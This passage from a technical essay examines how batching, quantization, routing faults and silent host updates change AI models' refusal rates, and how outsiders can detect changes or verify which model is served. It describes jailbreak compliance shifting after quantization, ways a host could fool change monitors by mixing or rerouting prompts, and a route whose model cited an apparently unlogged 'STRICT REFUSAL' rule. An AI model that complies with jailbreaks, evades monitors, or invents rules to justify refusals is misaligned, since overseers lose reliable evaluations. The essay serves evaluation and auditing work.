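For most tokens, $m$ is much larger than any rounding error. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the exception with a recipe that calls for sugar, flour and either "eggs" (probability 0.500) or "butter" (0.499). A tiny change can make "butter" the more likely token.

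A prompt near the refusal boundary produces a near-tie of this kind. When a model firmly refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, the first word of a refusal is much more likely than the first word of an answer. For an ambiguous question, such as which cleaning products give off poisonous gas, "Sorry" and "Sure" might be almost equally likely. The first few tokens matter most, because the model writes everything after them as a continuation. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) cites earlier evidence that refusal is concentrated in those tokens.

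Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Gond, Kamath and colleagues saw the same pattern with Llama-3.1-8B in *LLM-42* (2026). Answers to the same request under different batching often matched for hundreds of tokens, but once one token differed, the rest quickly diverged.

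### Batching and refusals

Batching can change the wording of an answer about Feynman without doing harm. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports four linked studies, all at temperature zero, of whether batching also changes refusals.

Study A covered three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters (weights). Kadadekar gave them harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round refusals) and questions that test for bias, with knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness questions as a control. A program labelled each answer. When the serving condition changed, 0.51 per cent of the safety labels and 0.14 per cent of the control labels changed too. In a smaller repeat on prompts chosen for their instability, the figures were 1.68 and 0.42 per cent.

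A human reviewer then read 63 of the changed cases and judged only 17 to be real changes in behaviour. The scoring program had misjudged the others, for instance by failing to recognise a reworded refusal. Kadadekar estimates a corrected rate of about 0.16 per cent, which is close to the uncorrected rate for the control questions. Much of the apparent gap between safety and capability may therefore have come from the scoring program.

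Study B extended the test to 15 models and 127,224 records and found no general tendency for safety answers to change more than others (the ratio of the two rates was 0.94). The share of safety answers that changed ranged from zero to 2.39 per cent across models, and the type of safety training did not predict this share. The best predictor was how often batching changed a model's text at all (a correlation of 0.91), which an operator can measure without judging any answers. More answers changed from compliance to refusal (159) than the reverse (81). All scoring was automatic, so these figures may include many false changes like those the reviewer found in Study A.

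In Study C, Kadadekar varied the other requests in the batch and detected no overall effect. But the test could reliably detect only differences of 4.7 percentage points or more, about thirty times the corrected rate from Study A. Of the 31 changes that did occur, 28 went in the unsafe direction, which is a worrying share, though 31 is a very small number. Kadadekar could also confirm in only 22.1 per cent of cases that requests had shared a batch.

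Study D tested whether the order in which numbers are added caused the label changes. Kadadekar took 55 cases from Study A whose labels had changed and ran them again in two modes on the same type of chip. With vLLM's standard kernels, 22 of the 55 labels changed. With *batch-invariant* kernels, which add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, no label or word of the text changed. This is strong evidence that the order of addition caused these particular changes, though it covers only one version of vLLM on one type of chip.

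Kadadekar concludes that batching can change refusals, but rarely and mainly in certain models. However, the models in Studies A and D were small, the corrected rate depends on one reviewer, and none of the evidence covers very large models, clusters in which many chips share a model, or sampling above temperature zero. Still, 0.16 per cent is 16 in 10,000, so a developer who claims that a system fails less than once in 10,000 requests has to account for batching, even if only half of the changes are in the harmful direction.

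### The price of repeatable answers

Operators could use batch-invariant kernels everywhere, but these kernels are slower because they can't adapt to the size of the batch. Thinking Machines Lab generated 1,000 short answers with an 8-billion-parameter model in 26 seconds using ordinary vLLM and 42 seconds using its improved deterministic version. LMSYS, the group behind another serving program called SGLang, reduced the slowdown. Its *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that the same 8B model took 34 per cent longer on average in deterministic mode with the two faster of three attention kernels. Individual results across all three ranged from 24 to 55 per cent longer. LMSYS recommends the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

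Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode reduced throughput by 24 to 36 per cent. They also found that one request for deterministic output can slow down every other request in its batch. A server handling 11 ordinary requests produced 931 tokens per second, but when one of the 11 required deterministic output, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels and throughput fell to 415 tokens per second.

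Their own system, LLM-42, avoids most of this slowdown. The server generates tokens with the fast kernels, then recomputes a fixed-size block of them in the same order every time. It keeps the tokens that match and resumes generating from the first mismatch. When one of 11 requests required determinism, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second. An operator could therefore require determinism only for evaluations and safety audits.

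If ordinary users get answers from the fast kernels, a deterministic safety evaluation tests a slightly different configuration from theirs. In Kadadekar's Study D, the batch-invariant mode produced no changes, so testing only that mode would have missed the 22 that occurred under standard kernels.

Thinking Machines Lab argues that engineers should treat unexplained numerical differences as problems to solve, rather than dismiss them on the grounds that the models are probabilistic anyway. When answers are repeatable, engineers can reproduce a reported failure exactly. They can also tell whether a code change altered the output, since any difference must then come from the code.

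Joshi and colleagues, by contrast, don't think identical text should be the default goal. They argue that a language model defines a probability for each possible answer, and that a single deterministic answer hides that distribution. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to some prompt 1 per cent of the time at the temperature its users have. Repeated tests at temperature zero will probably show the safe answer every time. With random sampling at the users' temperature, 100 runs have a 63 per cent chance of revealing at least one failure, and 300 runs have a 95 per cent chance. They want evaluators to check that the meaning of the answers and the frequencies of different outcomes are stable.

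Joshi and colleagues' objection is convincing against a single run at temperature zero, but much weaker against deterministic arithmetic. LMSYS's version of this arithmetic accepts a *seed*, a number that fixes the random choices, at any temperature. A tester can run the same prompt with 300 seeds, count the failures and reproduce each one exactly. Joshi and colleagues accept that identical outputs are extremely valuable for debugging, regression testing and some audits.

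### What rounding does to refusals

Kadadekar advises operators to check quantization before batching because quantization has much larger effects. Quantizing a model changes its stored weights, so they are the same only in the sense that nobody has retrained the model. People who run chat models on phones and laptops usually have a 4-bit copy, in which each weight takes one of sixteen values, whereas the developer evaluated the model at 16 bits.

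Servers can also leave the weights unchanged and quantize only the *KV cache*, which stores intermediate results for the text so far. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports how this affects refusals of 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard set. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) reports refusals of harmful medical requests. The table compares some of their results with Kaya's.

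| Model | Rounding | Measure | 16-bit original | Rounded version | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4-bit weights | Complies with jailbreaks | 45.0% | 34.8% | Kaya |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4-bit weights | Continues a harmful answer already begun | 18.0% | 24.2% | Kaya |
| Meditron-7B | 4-bit | Refuses harmful medical requests | 10.2% | 7.3% | *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* |
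| Mistral-7B | 4-bit cache | Refuses AdvBench requests | 63.1% | 61.9% | *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3-bit cache | Refuses AdvBench requests | 93.1% | 96.3% | *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* |
| DeepSeek-7B | 3-bit cache | Refuses AdvBench requests | 93.8% | 47.7% | *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2-bit cache | Refuses AdvBench requests | 99.0% | 8.1% | *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* |

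Rounding can add or remove refusals, so many individual responses can change while the average stays stable. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B's refusal rate fell by only 1.2 percentage points, but the model complied with 15.2 per cent of the requests it had previously refused. New refusals of other requests offset most of that loss. Kaya found a similar pattern in 8-bit copies of three models, where the judged label changed on 3 to 10 per cent of prompts but the overall rate did not change significantly.

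To test whether any disturbance of the same size would have the same effect as 4-bit rounding, Kaya also shuffled the rounding errors among the weights or replaced them with random noise of equal size. These changes raised compliance in some cases and lowered it in others, with an average effect close to zero. When Kaya scaled the real error from −1 to 2 times its original size, compliance changed almost in proportion. The shift therefore comes from the exact pattern of rounding in a particular copy. Neither the number of bits nor a general quality check predicts it. At half the real error, Llama-3.2-3B predicted ordinary text almost exactly as well as before, but its compliance with jailbreaks had already fallen by 5.8 points.

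The 4-bit Llama also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so its lower compliance didn't mean that it had become better at recognising harm. Kaya had not planned this comparison in advance.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports much larger losses in an audit of 51 combinations of model and format. Llama-3.2-1B's refusal rate fell 62 points under AWQ and 68 under GPTQ, two popular methods of 4-bit quantization, while its score on a standard measure of text quality rose. Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies lost at least ten points of refusal with little or no loss of quality. An operator who tested safety only if the quality check showed a problem would have approved those seven.

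For Llama-3.2-3B, the two researchers' results point in opposite directions. Kadadekar's GPTQ copy refused harmful requests 21 points less often than the original, while Kaya's GPTQ copy complied with jailbreaks 5 points less often. The researchers used different prompts and made their copies separately, and Kaya's finding about rounding patterns suggests that making the copies separately could by itself affect the results. Their results agree better for Q4_K_M, a format common on personal computers. Kaya found no significant shift in two models, and Kadadekar's judge scores changed by less than three points in six, although one of those six copies still failed Kadadekar's protocol.

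Some of the published effects may be measurement errors. Suppose a model refuses 80 per cent of harmful requests both before and after quantization, but words its refusals differently afterwards. If a keyword detector catches 95 per cent of the old refusals and 85 per cent of the new ones, the measured rate falls from 76 to 68 per cent even though the model refuses just as often. Abbas and colleagues found that a keyword detector caught only a third of the refusals in a human-labelled sample, partly because one family of models used a curly apostrophe that the detector didn't recognise. The sample deliberately included some of these known failures. With a corrected detector, the measured refusal rate fell by an average of 4.7 percentage points after 4-bit quantization across eight models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. After calibration against the human labels, the estimated rise in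 harmful compliance was 2.6 points. That estimate depends on 100 labelled responses, on which the two annotators agreed only modestly.

All these models are small by current standards, and none of the measurements covers the rounding that large commercial services apply to their own models. Among the models tested, 8-bit versions mostly kept their average refusal rates, but at 4 bits and below, an operator has to compare each copy with its original.

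### Three bugs at Anthropic

Anthropic's postmortem of September 2025 is the best public account of serving faults in a large commercial system. That postmortem and a later one about Anthropic's coding tool concern response quality, and neither reports a measured safety failure.

On 5 August, the router began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a forthcoming version that could read much longer texts. At first this affected 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests, which got worse answers.

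On 25 August, Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to servers that use Google's chips. After this change, a speed optimisation occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some users who asked questions in English got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters, and others got code with obvious syntax errors.

A third fault appeared at almost the same time. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers had found that their software sometimes dropped the most probable token because different parts of the calculation used different precision, and they had added a workaround. In late August 2025, they rewrote the token-selection code to fix the precision problem and removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed. The workaround had also been hiding a bug in the compiler, the program that translates the code for the chip. Once it was removed,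 a fast approximate method of finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Even switching on debugging tools could change whether the bug appeared.

On 29 August a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests among servers, made the first fault much worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. Routing was also "sticky", so if one of a user's requests went to the wrong server, the next was likely to go there too. About 30 per cent of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Far fewer requests were misrouted on other companies' platforms.

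Anthropic corrected the routing logic on 4 September and finished rolling out the fix two weeks later. It also withdrew the other two changes and switched to an exact method of finding the most probable tokens.

Before a release, Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, makes spot checks and tries the change on a small group of users, but none of these steps revealed the problem. Anthropic explains that its evaluations were noisy and that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a benchmark score may hardly change. The three faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms, which made the complaints look random. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the failed conversations. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and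 promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

### How routing alone can raise a failure rate

A small calculation with invented rates shows why a fault like this would matter for a safety property. Suppose that a correctly configured pool fails on 0.1 per cent of requests and a misconfigured pool on 2 per cent. If the router sends a share $r$ of requests to the misconfigured pool, the overall failure rate is

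$$F = (1-r)\times 0.1\% + r \times 2\%.$$

When $r$ rises from 0.8 per cent to 16 per cent, the overall rate $F$ rises from about 0.12 per cent to about 0.40 per cent. The rate more than triples, although the model hasn't changed and neither pool has become any worse.

Sticky routing would concentrate the harm in fewer sessions. If every request in a 50-request session goes to the misconfigured pool, and failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure is 64 per cent, compared with 5 per cent in the good pool.

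An evaluator who tests only the good pool will not see the problem. Sending 1,000 prompts through the public route should produce about one failure before the load-balancing change and four after it, but chance could easily produce or hide a difference that small. Testing each pool separately works much better, because 1,000 prompts to each should produce about one failure in the good pool and 20 in the other.

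### Changes above the serving layer

Product settings can have similar effects even when the servers work correctly. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (23 April 2026) traces a month of complaints to three changes in the software around the model. The API and the inference layer, which runs the model, were unaffected.

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long periods of reasoning made the program appear frozen. Users found it less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.
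- On 26 March, it released a change meant to delete old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for more than an hour. Because of a bug, the program went on deleting it at every turn, so Claude seemed forgetful and repeated itself. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added an instruction that limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in a final response. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no loss. A broader set of evaluations later showed a 3 per cent drop on one of them, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

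Anthropic did not catch the reasoning bug through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, or staff use of the product. The bug occurred only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. One experiment suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so Anthropic missed it even when testing builds meant for the public.

Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use the exact public build, and it has promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model every time it changes Claude Code's system prompt.

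### Testing the exact stack

Kadadekar calls the general remedy exact-stack validation, which means testing refusals with the same batch settings and kernels that users get. The incidents at Anthropic are a reason for commercial services to extend this to the router, the pools, the public build of the product and its default settings. Testers also need realistic traffic, since sending one prompt at a time to a quiet server won't produce the batch sizes that occur under heavy traffic.

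Testing the exact serving stack doesn't require a full safety evaluation after every server change. An operator can first send a fixed set of prompts through the old and new stacks and compare the text, with ordinary questions as a control. If batching or a new kernel leaves almost all of the text unchanged, Study B suggests that refusals are probably stable too. If much of the text changes, the operator should run the refusal tests and have people read a sample of the apparent changes before reporting a rate. Operators should always run refusal tests after quantization, because a quantized copy can pass every quality check and still have lost most of its refusals.

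Evaluators also need to record the pool, batch settings, precision and kernel version that produced each result. The company can get these from its own logs, but an outside evaluator who sends prompts through the public route usually can't tell which pool or kernel handled them.

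## Establishing which system is being served

An outsider who cannot find out which kernel handled a request usually cannot prove which model answered it either. Most people who rely on published safety evaluations are outsiders, including regulators, researchers and companies that build on someone else's model. Suppose a developer publishes test results for configuration $A$ in May, and a hospital starts using the service in September. If the hospital knew that $A$ was still running, it could use the results. If it knew what had changed, it could ask for evidence about the difference. If it knows neither, it cannot estimate $|F(B) - F(A)|$ for the configuration $B$ it is using, so it cannot rely on the results for that service, even though they are still true of $A$.

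A good result in May doesn't make up for this. *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, a paper on testing before and after updates, gives a proof that tests of a model's visible responses cannot reliably determine whether it will stay aligned after an update. The paper supports the proof with experiments.

### From the report to the response

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) calls the missing connection between an evaluation and the system being served a chain of custody. The evaluation report has to name the snapshot that the evaluators tested, using an identifier that customers can request through the API (the interface through which other programs call the model). Each response then has to carry the identifier of the snapshot that produced it, so that the customer can find the right report. The customer also needs proof, beyond the company's word, that this identifier is true and that the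 weights, system prompt and filters match the ones in the evaluation.

Many customers use an alias, which can point to different snapshots over time. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has offered the alias `deepseek-chat` since May 2024, and its release notes list ten releases under that name over nineteen months. A researcher who reports a refusal rate for "deepseek-chat" without a date could be describing any of the ten. Readers can match a dated result to one of these releases because DeepSeek published the changes, but they have no such record for a silent update, such as an unannounced change to a filter.

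Even a long safety report can omit which snapshot of a model was tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives safety scores for `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`, while the API offers dated snapshots such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07`. Abraham and Bucknall point out that the card does not specify which snapshot produced the scores.

### What companies disclose

Abraham and Bucknall scored nine companies that serve their own models on 29 questions, worth up to 37 points in all. They gave credit only for what an outsider could confirm from public documents, terms of service and ordinary API access. The mean was 16.4 points, and scores ranged from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI.

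| Practice | Companies |
|---|---|
| Uses versioned or dated model identifiers | 9 of 9 |
| Publishes quantitative safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Compares the safety of successive versions | 6 of 9 |
| Documents a snapshot that customers can pin | 5 of 9 |
| Publishes which snapshot each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
| Flags safety-relevant changes in its release notes | 2 of 9 |
| Names the evaluated snapshot in the safety report | 1 of 9 |
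| Lets an outsider check that the served system is the evaluated one | 0 of 9 |
| Discloses which snapshot its chatbot is running | 0 of 7 |

Anthropic is the only company that names the snapshot it evaluated, and even its results are only partly tied to the released model. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic states that the evaluations ran on the final released snapshot. But some of the dangerous-capability figures are the highest values from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. Reporting the highest value is cautious, but it doesn't describe the model that customers use.

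Eight of the nine companies publish release notes, but only three or four (the paper gives both numbers) describe changes in individual models' behaviour as well as new launches.

The scorecard also covers seven hosts, which are services that run other developers' models. Six hosts scored three points on four questions about hosting, and Fireworks AI scored two. Only Together AI discloses the numerical precision at which it runs each model. It serves OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format, while Groq serves the same weights at an undisclosed precision. Since 4-bit rounding can remove most of a small model's refusals, the missing information could matter a great deal to Groq's customers. Microsoft's Azure runs OpenAI's models behind content filters that OpenAI's own API does not apply, so test results from one service don't carry over to the other.

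Outsiders who run their own tests may break a contract. Abraham and Bucknall count restrictions on benchmarking in six of the nine companies' terms of service. Only Cohere's terms prohibit it explicitly. The other five (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI) forbid certain competitive uses, which they could plausibly extend to benchmarking. Counting all six is a strict reading, but it has some precedent. In July 2025 Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause of this kind, and benchmarking was among the concerns reported in the press. Cohere still has the highest score as a share of the points available to it, at 62.9 per cent, so a high score doesn't mean that outsiders can check much. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for good-faith benchmarking and three kinds of trigger for disclosure and re-evaluation.

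One rater assigned every score. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores but did not score the companies again, so there is no measure of how much two raters would disagree. A second rater could well have changed the ranking by a few places. The zeros are more reliable, because the researchers searched for counterexamples wherever no company met a criterion. The scores measure only disclosure, so a company with a low score may keep excellent internal records and never change a model without testing it.

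*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), reports an audit of 13 providers, seven developers and six hosts. No provider's public documentation met the full chain-of-custody criterion. The paper also reports four small probes of live systems. The first examined responses that redirect a user for safety reasons without refusing, which a count of refusals would miss. The second found that different endpoints (addresses at which a host serves a particular model) for DeepSeek V3 behaved differently. The third found differences between languages within a single deployment. The fourth repeated fixed prompts under deterministic settings for 30 days and found variation over time.

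The researchers could not determine what caused these differences. Two DeepSeek endpoints might differ because one host had quantized the weights, added a system prompt or installed a filter. A change over 30 days might come from new weights or from a new kernel. The difference between languages might already have been present in the evaluated model. To choose between these explanations, they would have needed to know which evaluated system each endpoint was supposed to match, and the public documents didn't include that information.

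A matching version string does not establish that two routes serve the same system. The essay *The name is not the model* describes two routes to Google's Gemini that both reported `gemini-3.1-pro-preview-20260219` but behaved differently. On one route, about one refusal in ten cited a numbered "STRICT REFUSAL" rule that was absent from the logged prompt, while no refusal on the other route did. The caller could not tell whether the model had invented the rule or a hidden layer of the service had supplied it.

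### Detecting a change from outside

Outsiders can test whether a service's behaviour has changed even if they cannot see the system behind it. They use a two-sample test, which has four steps.

1. Collect the samples. The tester sends the same prompts with the same settings at two different times and keeps the answers.
2. Choose a statistic, a single number that measures how far apart the two sets of answers are.
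3. Find out how large that number gets by chance. The tester mixes all the answers together, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes and recalculates the statistic, many times over. The share of random splits that give a value at least as large as the real one is the *p-value*.
4. Compare the p-value with a false-alarm rate, $\alpha$, fixed in advance. If the p-value is below $\alpha$, the tester reports a change.

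In an invented example, a tester asks a model to name a colour ten times in June and ten times in July. In June it answers "red" eight times and "blue" twice, and in July the numbers are reversed. The share of "red" falls by 0.6. Of all the ways to split the 20 answers into two groups of ten, 2.3 per cent produce a difference at least that large in either direction. The tester reports a change if the significance level $\alpha$ is 5 per cent, but not if it is 1 per cent.

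The false-alarm rate applies to each test, so false alarms accumulate when a tester monitors a service continuously. Hourly tests with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would produce about 438 false alarms a year on a service that never changed. Reducing that to one a year requires an $\alpha$ of about 0.01 per cent. A stricter threshold lowers the test's *power*, the share of real changes it detects, unless the tester collects more samples.

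Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, applied this approach to whole answers. Their statistic starts from a similarity score $k$, the number of positions at which two answers have the same token. With $P$ as the reference model and $Q$ as the service under test, they estimate

$$\mathrm{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(y_P, y'_P)] + \mathbb{E}[k(y_Q, y'_Q)] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y_P, y_Q)].$$

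The test compares answers from two sources, and its result is above zero when answers from the same source resemble each other more than they resemble answers from the other source. The researchers asked models to continue 25 short passages from Wikipedia and collected an average of ten answers of up to 50 tokens for each passage. At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the test had a median power of 77.4 per cent against quantized and watermarked models. In the summer of 2024, they audited 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models, for less than a dollar each, and found that 11 deviated from the weights Meta released. At a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, the test would flag about one or two of 31 faithful endpoints by chance.

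Hosts that want to hide a substitution can make the test much weaker. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, used the same statistic on 8-bit copies of models. For the smaller models, its power stayed below 20 per cent. For larger models, it started higher but fell to about 5 per cent, no better than the false-alarm rate, when only a fifth of the answers came from the 8-bit copy. Mixing is so effective because MMD is a squared distance. If a share $\rho$ of the answers comes from a substitute, MMD falls to $\rho^2$ of its value for a complete swap, or 4 per cent when $\rho = 0.2$. *API-TAIL* (2026) treats small shares as the realistic case, because the host saves money while most responses stay genuine.

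Cai and colleagues also tried simpler checks. Classifiers trained to tell a quantized model's text from the original's were right about half the time, which is no better than guessing. Asking a model for its name revealed its family at best, and often not even that when a system prompt told it to claim to be Llama. At temperature zero, the services' answers across 100 prompts never exactly matched those of a local copy of the model, even with the same decoding settings, so comparing text would flag every host, whether or not it had swapped the model.

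### Cheaper detectors

Two later methods look at a single token per request. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the letter "x" and ask for one token of output, together with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These numbers fluctuate from request to request because of batching and differences between servers. The researchers therefore average each token's log probability over repeated requests in both periods, and use the mean absolute difference as their statistic:

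$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|.$$

Here $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ are the two averages for token $i$, and $n$ is the number of different tokens seen. The main obstacle is access to log probabilities. Only 23 per cent of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many hosts, returned them.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, need only the output token. They look for *border inputs*, prompts for which the two most likely tokens are almost tied. As with refusals under batching, a tiny numerical change can decide such a tie. They find these prompts by sending short random inputs three times each at temperature zero and keeping those that produce more than one answer. This search worked on 78 per cent of 131 commercial endpoints. They record 50 answers to each border input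 as a reference, then later collect three answers to each of five border inputs and measure how far the answer frequencies have moved.

Using five prompts prevents many false alarms. When two tokens are exactly tied, three answers agree by chance a quarter of the time, which makes an unchanged model look as if it has settled on one token. If the prompts behave independently, this happens on all five in only about one check in 1,000.

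Both groups of researchers tested their detectors on slightly altered copies of small open-weight models. The table shows each detector's AUC, the probability that it scores a changed model higher than an unchanged one (random guessing gives 0.5). The costs are based on OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1.

| Detector | What it uses | AUC | Hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | 50-token answers to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |
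| Algebra benchmark | Answers to 100 multiple-choice questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Border inputs | One token from each of 5 prompts, 3 times | 0.9 | $2.20 |

The last row comes from the 2026 experiments, which used more models and a wider range of changes, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others. Still, the cost difference is large enough that a university or a small regulator could afford continuous monitoring.

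On live services, there is usually no record to check an alarm against. Chauvin and colleagues used log-probability tracking to check 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. They flagged only jumps at least 12 standard deviations above an endpoint's recent average and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. When they had asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius AI would not share details, and xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. The border-input detector found lasting changes on 8 of 53 endpoints over 23 days. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of these changes, in which the company redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to an entirely different model with 14 billion parameters.

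### Why an alarm is not a safety finding

A change in a model's answer to "x" doesn't show how often the model helps with cyberattacks. One of the 37 suspected changes was probably cosmetic, since the probabilities stayed the same and only the text attached to the tokens changed. The switch from one Mistral model to another could have changed almost anything. Both set off an alarm, and in either case someone would have to rerun the safety tests to find out whether the failure rate had changed.

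Honest changes of settings can also look like model substitution. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports that one audit flagged a different underlying model 78 per cent of the time and a small change of temperature 8 per cent of the time, but flagged a change in the same model's reasoning effort from minimal to high 61 per cent of the time. A host may also choose its own sampling limits, repetition penalties and default system prompt, usually without documenting them. *API-TAIL* warns that an auditor who compares a service with a single reference deployment will mistake such choices for substitution. Even if the host is honest, a safety evaluator has reason to retest after an undisclosed change of reasoning effort or system prompt.

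Safety may have changed even if a monitor raises no alarm. An operator could loosen the filter for questions about weapons without changing the answer to "x", which the filter never blocked. If a router sends only medical questions to a new model, a monitor whose prompts include no medical questions will miss the switch. Small samples are also likely to miss rare failures. If an update raises an agent's failure rate from 1 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000, a sample of 250 answers taken afterwards has only a 12 per cent chance of containing even one failure.

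Changes to the weights are often easier to detect, since ordinary fine-tuning alters behaviour well outside the subject of the training data. For example, Gao and colleagues used a model's continuations of Wikipedia passages to detect that it had been trained on computer code. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small number of added weights, is harder to detect. Chauvin and colleagues found that one training step on a small Qwen model changed the weights about 3,000 times less with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, and every detector they tried had difficulty with LoRA.

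A dishonest host could also recognise a monitor's prompts and send them to the original model. Chauvin and colleagues accept this, but argue that rerouting the prompts risks creating inconsistencies elsewhere that would damage the host's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. Border inputs are harder to anticipate because they differ between endpoints, but the monitor may have to search for new ones after each change, according to *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026).

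Evaluators can reduce these blind spots by adding safety-related prompts. The position paper *ICML Should Treat Hosted LLM APIs as Versioned Dependencies* proposes that research papers relying on a hosted API include a small set of repeatable probes, which can include refusal checks. By rerunning those checks, a later reader could at least find out whether the service still refuses the same requests.

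### When the host reports the hash

Replicate, one of the seven hosts in the scorecard, labels each deployment with a content hash (a fingerprint of the deployed files) and keeps old versions available under their own hashes. Abraham and Bucknall call this the strongest form of identification they found. They write that an evaluator who records the hash can later verify that the served files are bit-for-bit identical to the ones tested.

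This is true if the host is honest and its systems work correctly. But the customer receives only the hash and never sees the files, so a host that had switched to a cheaper model could keep returning the old hash. An honest host could also return the wrong hash if its software copies the hash from the customer's request into the response. If a routing fault like Anthropic's in 2025 then sent the request to the wrong servers, the response would still contain the expected hash. Computing the hash from the weights loaded on the chip would reveal the error, but the customer can't tell which method the host uses.

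With open weights, an auditor can download the files, compute their hash and run the evaluation on that exact copy. The hash proves which files the auditor tested, but not which files the host used to answer a particular customer. If the host shares the random seed, the auditor can rerun the customer's request on the trusted copy and compare the tokens, allowing for small numerical differences. *DiFR* (2025) distinguishes this check from model equality testing, which shows only that the answers are statistically consistent with the reference model. Rerunning with the shared seed gives stronger evidence because it tests a specific answer. For a closed model, only the developer or someone it trusts with the weights can run this check.

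A digital signature on the hash would show who is making the claim. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), explains that customers first decide whether they trust the signer, and can withdraw that trust if a signed claim turns out to be false. CoSAI argues that this makes it easier to react when something goes wrong in the supply chain. However, a signed claim can still be false, and the signer faces no consequences until somebody discovers it.

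### Proof from the hardware

With hardware attestation, the customer no longer has to trust the hash the host reports. The host runs the model in a *trusted execution environment*, an isolated area of the processor that protects the program and data inside from the host's other software. The hardware measures what the host loads there and signs the measurement with a key tied to the chip. The customer checks the signature and compares the measurement with the one in the evaluation report. Customers could do this even if the weights are secret, provided the evaluators received a signed measurement when they ran their tests.

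Cai and colleagues measured how much the protection slows a server running a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on one Nvidia H100 chip. With 64 simultaneous requests, the protected server produced about 3 per cent fewer tokens per second, and users waited 16 per cent longer for the first token. With one request at a time, it produced 15 per cent fewer tokens per second. These figures suggest that the slowdown is acceptable for a busy service, although they do not cover models that need many chips. The main alternative is a cryptographic proof that a particular model produced a particular answer. According to Chauvin and colleagues, one such system needs several minutes to generate a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters.

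Attestation still requires trust in the chip's manufacturer, and customers can use it only if the host offers it. Somebody also has to inspect the software inside the protected area. A valid signature on an unknown program proves little, because the program could forward every request to a different server. Cai and colleagues therefore argue that the serving software needs open-source components and that customers need a reliable way to obtain the correct hashes.

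The scope of the measurement matters as much as the signature. If the host attests only the weights and the serving program, it can still change the system prompt, the filter or the routing rules without changing the attestation result. To cover these parts, the host could move them into the protected area or include their hashes in the signed record. No such record would cover the external websites that an agent visits or the people who review its actions.

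## How retraining and new versions shift safety behaviour

A customer may learn from a change detector or a signed measurement that a service is running a new model. To decide whether the old safety results are still a reasonable guide, the customer also needs to know how retraining tends to affect a model's refusals and its behaviour as an agent.

### Why harmless training can weaken refusals

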